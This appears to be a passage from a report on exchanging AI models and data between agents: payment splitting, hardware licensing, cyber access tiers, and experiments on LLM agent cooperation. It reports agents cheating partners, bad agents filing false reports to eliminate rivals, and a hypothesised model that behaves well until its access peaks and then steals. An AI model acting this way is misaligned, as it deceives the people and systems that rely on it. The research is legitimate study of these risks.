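Suppose an agent sells a copy of a model that recognises crop diseases. A working copy is worth $100 to the buyer. The seller keeps its own copy but expects to lose $60 of business once the buyer can run the model too. They agree on a price of $80. These are the same figures as in the soil sale, but here splitting the file into 1,000 pieces doesn't help. The first 999 pieces are worth nothing to the buyer and cost the seller nothing, so the last piece carries the full $100 of value and the full $60 loss.

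The parties can still split the payment. Write u for the amount the buyer still owes when the last piece is due, s for the seller's exit cost and b for the buyer's. A seller that withholds the last piece avoids a $60 loss but gives up u. A buyer that leaves after receiving it saves u. The exchange is safe if

60 − s ≤ u ≤ b

The parties can find a suitable u only if s and b add up to at least $60. If their exit costs are equal, each must be at least $30. The buyer then pays $50, receives the model and pays the remaining $30. The soil sale, by contrast, could finish in a limited number of rounds with any exit cost above zero.

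Future business can supply the $30 only if the parties are fairly sure of meeting again. Each deal earns each side $20, so all future deals are worth $30 to each side at a discount factor of 0.6. The four-round soil sale needed a discount factor of only 0.2. An established seller with $60 of reputation at stake could instead take the full price in advance, even from an anonymous buyer. But exit costs have to grow with the value of the model. If the seller stood to lose $60 million, the two sides would need combined exit costs of $60 million.

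This sale is difficult because a competitor's copy of the weights would harm their original owner. If the buyer were not a competitor, the seller would lose nothing by sending the file. The weights would then be a one-way item, like the encryption key in reputation locking, and the buyer could pay first because the seller would have no reason to withhold them.

### Swaps between competitors

*Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026) studies the harm to an agent when its rivals hold more goods. Drug companies, for example, may swap research data even though each would prefer its rivals to have less of it. In the model, an agent's payoff is the number of goods it holds, minus a penalty β for each good that a rival holds. β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the two agents compete.

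When two agents swap, each gains 1 from the new good and loses β because its partner also gains a good. Each is better off by 1 − β, and all their other competitors are worse off.

A planner knows what each agent holds and how strongly each pair competes. It proposes swaps in rounds, without money, and a swap goes ahead if both agents accept. An agent might turn down a beneficial swap because it hopes to trade later with an agent it competes with less. It might also refuse a common good from one partner, hoping to get that good elsewhere and something rarer from this partner.

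Yang and Kandasamy's protocol, CLEAR, removes both reasons to refuse. It schedules as many swaps as possible for each pair, in order from the pair that competes least to the pair that competes most. When a pair has nothing left to swap, the protocol checks whether changing the goods exchanged in earlier swaps would allow another swap.

Yang and Kandasamy prove that an agent does best to accept every proposal if all the others do, and that it never gains by staying out. When the protocol ends, no pair has a profitable swap left that it hasn't already refused. If everyone accepts, the protocol finishes after one round, but it must allow for more because, for some starting positions, no protocol limited to a single round can achieve these results.

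The planner has to know in advance who holds what, because agents can gain by hiding goods. Suppose one agent holds goods 1 and 2, a second holds only good 1 and a third holds only good 2. If all three are truthful, the second and third swap. If the first agent hides good 2, the planner may pair that agent with the third instead. The first agent then gets no new good, but it stops the second from getting good 2.

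Swapping can also leave everyone worse off, even though each swap benefits the two agents who make it. Suppose three agents each hold a different good and compete strongly, with β at 0.9. Each swap raises each partner's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the third agent's by 1.8. Once every pair has swapped, all three agents hold every good, and each agent's payoff has fallen from −0.8 to −2.4.

The model assumes that each partner delivers a genuine good. If an agent could send an empty file instead, it would gain 1 rather than 1 − β. Suppose two agents have something new to swap each period and never deal again after a betrayal. Honesty then pays if

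(1 − β) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that the discount factor has to be at least β. Strong competitors with β at 0.9 need more patience than the partners in the data swap, who needed 0.875.

Agents in the model also can't pass on goods they receive. Among laboratories and companies, legal agreements and the risk of exclusion from later deals support such a rule. An anonymous agent could break it with almost no penalty, and the original owner might never find out who leaked the file. Yang and Kandasamy expect that agents would be reluctant to share scarce goods if receivers could trade them onward.

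### Lending a model instead of handing it over

An owner can avoid some of these problems by keeping the model's weights on its own server and answering customers' requests from there. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The owner can sell use of the model one request at a time, watch how customers use it and stop serving anyone who breaks the rules.

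Remote access works only if the owner can protect the weights on its servers from theft and stop customers from rebuilding the model. A customer can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers it buys. Limits on the number of requests slow this down. The customer has to let the owner see its requests and depends on a service that may end.

Data owners can do something similar by running a buyer's program on their own machines and returning only the result. The crop-insurance start-up could tell the soil agent how green a field was without releasing the photograph. But the buyer keeps each answer, and enough answers may reveal most of what the photographs show.

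Secure hardware lets customers run a model on their own machines without being able to read its weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a scheme in which the customer's device has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the device's owner can't look into. The device sends the vendor a report on its hardware, which the vendor checks against the manufacturer's certificates. The vendor then sends a decryption key that only this device can unlock, so an encrypted copy of the model can't be used on any other machine.

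This depends on the manufacturer keeping its keys safe and on nobody reading the weights from memory while the model runs. It also prevents only copying, so the vendor can't end access unless the key expires.

A more drastic method is to build the weights into the chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the company Taalas makes chips that each run one model permanently, at about ten times the speed of a graphics processor. The seller can't take back a chip it has delivered, but it can deliver ten chips one at a time and stop if the buyer doesn't pay. Each chip is useful on its own, so the buyer gets more capacity with every delivery. The model becomes something like an ordinary physical good, although the buyer can run it for as long as the first chip lasts, even if deliveries stop.

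Licences that expire let the owner end access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that needs a cryptographic key to run. Each key allows a fixed amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the licensor can refuse to renew the licence. This lets the licensor punish an operator without intervening in the machine.

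These proposals are mainly for governments that want to control powerful chips, but a private lender of computing power could use the same method. If a licence covers ten hours of work, a borrower that stops paying gets at most ten more hours. Shorter licences reduce what a defector can take, but they leave honest users more exposed to failures at the licensor. A licensor that can switch off a customer's machines can also use that power to demand more money.

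The method also needs chips that their operators can't tamper with. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that firmware updates might add licences to current AI chips, with renewal depending on a chip's reported activity or location. In discussing how to locate chips, it notes that current ones may be unable to protect their private keys from a physical attack. A borrower that extracted such a key could send false reports and keep its licence.

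### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each version was a complete model, which avoided the problem of releasing parts that are useless on their own. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

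In August, OpenAI said that the final release would depend partly on research by four partner institutions and on how people used the 774-million-parameter version. Malicious use might have changed its plans. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was also more willing to publish the largest model because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous model's, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

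The release therefore depended only on users' collective past conduct. Someone who misused the August model might have delayed the next one for everyone but would have kept the model they had, and responsible users got nothing that others didn't. OpenAI could pause between stages but couldn't undo any of them. It did let its research partners study the full-size model early, and it published a legal agreement for sharing models between organisations, though such an agreement relies on an enforceable contract.

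Other groups could also build the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher announced plans to publish his own version in defiance of OpenAI. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that such efforts had made withholding the model pointless. Others praised the staged release for starting a discussion about publication. The critics have the stronger point about deterrence, because a threat to withhold the next model has little effect on someone who can get an equivalent elsewhere.

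### Access tiers for current models

The leading laboratories now keep their strongest models on servers and widen access in steps. Several of these programmes concern cybersecurity, where the same skill can help someone repair a system or break into it. In June 2026, Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Its plans for wider release depended largely on safeguards against misuse that, Anthropic said, no developer it knew of had yet built. The timing of wider release therefore depended more on the company's readiness than on how the first organisations behaved.

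Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers with progressively fewer restrictions. Applicants for the lowest tier, Defense Access, verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations must also confirm that they meet certain security standards. Red Team Access, which allows users to develop attacks for authorised tests, requires evidence of experience. A small testing firm without well-known credentials needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a document such as a client reference from the last 12 months. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

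Past conduct matters here mostly as a reputation earned elsewhere. The evidence shows that a firm is real and competent, and a client reference may also show that it was honest. But Anthropic doesn't list a period of good behaviour in one tier as a requirement for the next. A company with Defense Access that wants a higher tier has to apply with the evidence required for that tier.

Withdrawal of access depends more directly on conduct. Anthropic may narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it keeps most participants' data to help it detect misuse. Identity checks make it harder for someone who loses access to return under a new name.

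OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, serves thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) says the programme is based on the idea that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI considers each applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could help strengthen cybersecurity. Daybreak too requires approval for each tier, and users in the higher tier need further approval to use OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

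OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large gap between the programme's two tiers in a test with requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits. The general model with Blue, the lower tier, completed 2.0% of the requests, and the specialised model in Red, the higher tier, completed 95.0%. In the access example, a thief that expects such a jump does better to wait for it. Good behaviour in Blue would therefore be weak evidence of what a user would do in Red, and evidence from outside the programme is probably more informative.

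OpenAI can also withdraw access, and not only for misconduct. Individuals lose it if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key, and they must then reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also removed some Blue users after an error in its own verification process and made them reapply. In June 2026, Techzine reported, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model temporarily and halt the rollout of Mythos 5. If users expect to lose access however they behave, they have less reason to behave well.

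Both companies restrict onward sharing. OpenAI bans Daybreak users from reselling access or using it to serve customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on customers' behalf and doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. These rules are easier to enforce than a ban on sharing a downloaded file, because every request passes through servers that the company or its cloud partners run. Legal terms also bind the users, so neither programme relies on self-enforcement alone.

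A company that cuts off a user can't take back what the model has already produced. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in one operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. A dishonest user who found even a few of them would still have them after losing access. The deterrent therefore depends on how much a user can extract before the company notices, and on what those results would sell for.

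## Whether language-model agents respond to these mechanisms in experiments

The calculations so far assume that someone weighs what an agent can take now against what it would lose later. A language model running on its own may not do this. It might cheat when honesty would gain it more, cooperate by default, or misread a partner's record. Researchers have begun to test this by having models play games for points.

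### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) ran the broadest comparison. It tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and goes to all three in equal shares. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who quadruples it and then either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2 and the other earns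 the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, each player met a random new partner every round. A short record showed the partner's own recent games, and a long record also showed those of the partner's earlier partners, of their partners, and so on. With mediation, players could delegate their move to a program, whose move depended on who else had delegated. With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on each other's moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

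Each combination ran three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. On the scale below, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
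| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |

Contracts and mediation did best, but both relied on the experiment's software to make every agreed payment and carry out every mediator's move. Agents on the open internet lack such enforcement. Among the arrangements that agents must maintain themselves, dealing repeatedly with the same partner recovered more than half of the possible gain, and a record that followed agents to new partners recovered less than a third.

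The trust game is the most similar of the four games to the access example, because one party hands something over and the other can keep it. Reputation worked much better in the trust game than in the other three, so the low average may understate how well reputation would work between a provider and its users.

The incentives also made honesty easier to sustain than it is in the data swap. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two honest players get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player that cheats an honest partner gets 3. Honesty can therefore be the better strategy at any discount factor of 0.5 or more. The experiment used 0.8, while the data swap needs at least 0.875. Models that fail to cooperate under these conditions would probably do worse in trades where the discount factor is closer to the minimum required.

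### Why a record helped so little

Part of the trouble was that the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record. Early defection damages only one relationship if partners stay together, but if they change every round, a few defectors can undermine cooperation across the whole group, because each victim that retaliates then has a defection on its own record.

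Under the reputation mechanism, the models were also less willing to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Only first-round players lacked a history, so the models may simply have been more inclined to cooperate at the start. If the lack of history itself caused the difference, an agent would be treated better under a new name than with a good record, which would encourage identity resets. Against a partner that had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time.

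The long record lowered the average from 0.321 to 0.227. In theory it should have helped, because it lets an agent distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat, which the short record can't always do. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a given history. In 58% of the reasoning that the researchers examined under reputation, the models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a far higher share than under any other mechanism.

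Further tests in the prisoner's dilemma fit this explanation. Cutting the record from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54 with the long record and from 0.41 to 0.49 with the short one. Cooperation under the short record fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though more future business should make honesty more attractive. These models were therefore not making the comparison that the access example assumes. However, each setting ran only three times, and the pattern was less regular with the long record.

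### Two experiments in which reputation worked

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). They gave 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini a reputation system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent writes a short judgement of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also pass on gossip.

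The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one side promises to share the returns and can break the promise. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. These are the average rates of cooperation in the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
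|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points. Without gossip, an agent knows only about partners it has met, but in a group of 20 agents that can choose whom to deal with, the same partners will often meet again. The experiment is therefore better evidence for remembering partners and dropping bad ones than for a public record that protects strangers.

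Some of the agents also had prosocial personalities from the start. These agents can't have produced the result alone, since cooperation collapsed without the reputation system even with them present. But they gave the others somebody worth trusting, and an anonymous market may not have such agents.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed both advantages. Their agents were all self-interested and met random partners, never the same one twice. In each meeting, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. The recipient then posted a public comment about the giver, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible in this game if the discount factor is at least the payoff given up divided by the benefit to the recipient. The same ratio set how many partners need to know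 an agent's record.

The experiment included eight models, with five runs each. Without comments, the four reasoning models never helped, and GPT-4o mini helped most often of the four chat models, 36% of the time. With comments, the rate of helping ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Each agent decided only four times per run whether to help, so the results provide little evidence about whether cooperation lasts.

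The reasoning models also responded to incentives roughly as theory predicts. They generally cooperated more when the discount factor was higher. When they knew which round was last, they mostly refused to help, even with public comments. The data swap breaks down by the same reasoning when both agents know the final week.

Here is how the three designs differ:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
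|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' aims | Own points | Some prosocial, some selfish | Own points |
| Partners | Random | Random or chosen | Random |
| Information about a partner | List of recent moves | Written judgements and scores | Public comments |
| Models | Six, mixed together | Mainly GPT-4o mini | Eight, with separate results |
| Result with reputation | 23–32% of the possible gain | 85–98% cooperation | 60–100% cooperation |

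Altruists and a choice of partners do not seem to be essential, since Zhu and colleagues got high cooperation without either. Both successful systems gave agents somebody's opinion of a partner, while the agents in *CoopEval* had to interpret a list of moves themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the comments with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared understanding of what the digits meant. Even when they had a shared understanding, several models did worse than with comments.

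This is probably the best explanation of the disagreement, but the studies also used different games and models, and nobody has tested all three kinds of record on the same agents. If this explanation is right, the mixed rating scales in the agent registries would be a problem even if every rating were genuine.

### A market with cheats in it

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built something closer to a real market. Each of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 could make one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 points to an agent that needed it. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents in the prompt that they had no obligation to cooperate.

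The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added 4 programs that always cheated after round 50, another 4 after round 100 and another 8 after round 150, by which time cheats made up almost half the market. In every version, agents could send messages, post public warnings and remember how each partner had treated them. The table shows what the average honest agent earned when Ng and Shen added one further mechanism:

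| Mechanism | Points over 200 rounds | Compared with messages alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | +29% |
| Choosing trading links, with public scores | 1,352 | +12% |
| Automatic regulator | 1,288 | +7% |
| Messages alone | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 | −30% |
| Costly sanctions | 685 | −43% |

Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences could be luck.

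Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had handed a trade to the mediator. Agents used it for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market, the most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings by 13%. The mediator is an idealized version of the trusted third party in the soil sale, since it charges nothing, never makes mistakes and always knows whether the goods are real.

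The reputation scores were too lenient on cheats. Every agent, including new cheats, started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade counted for 10% of the new score, so a cheat that stole five times in a row still had a score of 0.59. This weakness can't explain the whole result, because reputation was already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. The scores may have added little to what agents already knew from experience and public warnings. Public scores did better when agents could also cut their links to bad partners, which is consistent with RepuNet's success.

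Contracts performed much worse than in *CoopEval*. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts, of which 3,330 reached execution, and they breached 708 (21%) of those. Some of the breaches may have come from the programs that always cheated. The penalty for a breach was fixed at 6 points, twice the value of one unit, so it protected larger deals less. Ng and Shen also blame the extra steps of proposing, reviewing and signing. Agents completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages.

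Costly sanctions let an agent spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen argue that the sanctions failed because each agent left it to others to spend points punishing cheats. This could explain why sanctions didn't help, but a market in which nobody used them should have done about as well as one with messages alone. By round 50, before any cheats had arrived, honest agents had earned only 189 points in the market with sanctions, compared with 318 in the one with messages alone. The agents may have sanctioned one another, or a single run may have gone badly.

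### Agents that abuse the penalties

Most of these experiments assume that the system can identify who cheated. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had agents report one another instead. The agents competed to market products on social media, to give the better chatbot answer, or to catch fish from a shared lake. Half the agents followed the rules. Ye and Steinhardt made the other half bad, either by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, or by telling it to win at all costs. They ran each setting eight times, for 15 rounds each time.

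Under the simplest rule, any report permanently removed the accused agent. Bad agents trained on harmful material used false reports to remove competitors, although nothing in their training or instructions had mentioned this. In the social media and chatbot settings, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same bad agents mostly reported real violations, probably because removing an agent that overfished left more for everyone else. Agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

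Having a small model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing anyone who filed a false report worked best in several settings where abuse was blatant, but in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents also make mistakes.

The most dependable rule gave each agent a reliability score as a reporter. With v correct reports and f false ones, the score is

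(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

The 3 in front of the bracket sets how harshly the rule penalizes false reports, and Ye and Steinhardt also tried other values. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. An agent with ten correct and ten false reports has a score of about 0.07, so the system gives it almost no weight. If every false report counted the same as a correct one, its score would be 0.52. The growing penalty prevents an agent from offsetting dishonest reports with honest ones. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

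A market that cancels a thief's whole record could use a similar rule to decide whose accusations to investigate. But the experiment measures only how accurately each rule removes bad agents, not whether the threat of removal makes any of them behave better. The removed agents also could not return.

### Strangers, new names and rising stakes

When an agent can return under a new name, its partners can't know its past. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, studied a market of such strangers, using 20 simple programs rather than language models. The programs learned from their own scores which moves earned the most points. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. After each round, either player could leave for a random new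 partner, who would know nothing about its past.

In 20 simulations, most of the programs learned to defect in the first round with each new partner, stay with that partner despite the defection, and cooperate from the second round on. The share of games with mutual cooperation settled at about 75%. When the programs could not choose their partners, they learned to defect.

The hostile first round works like the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers, because a player that cheats and leaves has to go through it again. One such round is barely enough to deter cheating. A serial cheat that always finds a willing victim alternates between 1 point and 5, which averages 3 points a round, the same as an honest player gets in a lasting partnership. Cheats did worse in the simulations because the cooperative players had paired off, leaving mostly other cheats to meet.

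Two hostile rounds would cut the serial cheat's average to 2.3 points. When Russell and colleagues let the programs learn a separate rule for the second round, most learned to defect in both rounds. But mutual cooperation then reached only about 60%, because partners spent longer in the hostile phase and many left. The programs also needed millions of practice games to learn either pattern, so a language model that enters a market without such practice might behave quite differently.

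None of the language-model experiments above lets an agent drop a bad record, create new identities or return to an earlier state. A few test something similar. The cheats that joined Ng and Shen's market had perfect scores, as a defector would after resetting its identity. Zhu and colleagues added pairs of agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the pair, though two colluding agents are only a very small version of a Sybil attack.

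There is even less evidence about rising stakes. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models play investment games with different budgets. The models were somewhat less trusting when the budget was larger, and attempts to build rapport beforehand made DeepSeek invest less in the larger games. But these were separate games, each with its own budget. A limited search found no experiment in which the stakes rise during a single relationship between language models, so there are no results to compare with the human experiments on starting small.

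Such an experiment would be easy to design. A researcher could give a model a discount factor of 0.85, let its access grow by 5% per period, and tell it when growth will stop. According to the earlier calculation, a model that maximises its income should behave perfectly until its access reaches the maximum and then steal. The reasoning models' behaviour in games with a known last round suggests some would work this out.

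### Points and real money

In all these experiments, losing points has no real consequence for the model. The experiments measure how well it follows instructions to care about the score. This is still useful, because a controller with money at risk would give its agent similar instructions and want to know whether the agent could follow them. The experiments can also reveal faults in a mechanism before anyone relies on it, as the false reports did.

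These games can't show how a controller would respond to a penalty, because no model in them could replace an unreliable agent, pay for better checks, or close the business and open another.

In one part of *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost users to the others. With repetition it rose from 0.587 to 0.992, and with mediation and contracts it reached almost exactly 1. If controllers choose agents by their earnings, repeated dealing may work far better than the first results suggest. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't apply this method to reputation, where players have no fixed partners. The simulated users also had only six general-purpose models to choose from, while a real controller could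 build an agent specifically to cheat.

Real agents might cheat more or less than these did. A model that readily chooses A1 over A0 might refuse to fabricate soil readings, because its developer trained it not to commit fraud. Many controllers also won't tell their agents to care only about their own gain, an instruction that caused much of the lost welfare in Huang and colleagues' experiments. On the other hand, these games mostly record every defection correctly and at once, while a buyer might need days to discover that its data is fake. The models tested also all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding ways to cheat that nobody listed for them.

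The cooperation rates are therefore a poor basis for deciding how large a bond should be or how much access to give a stranger. To get a better basis, researchers would need to give controllers real money, let them keep what their agents earn, and let them rename, copy and reset those agents freely.
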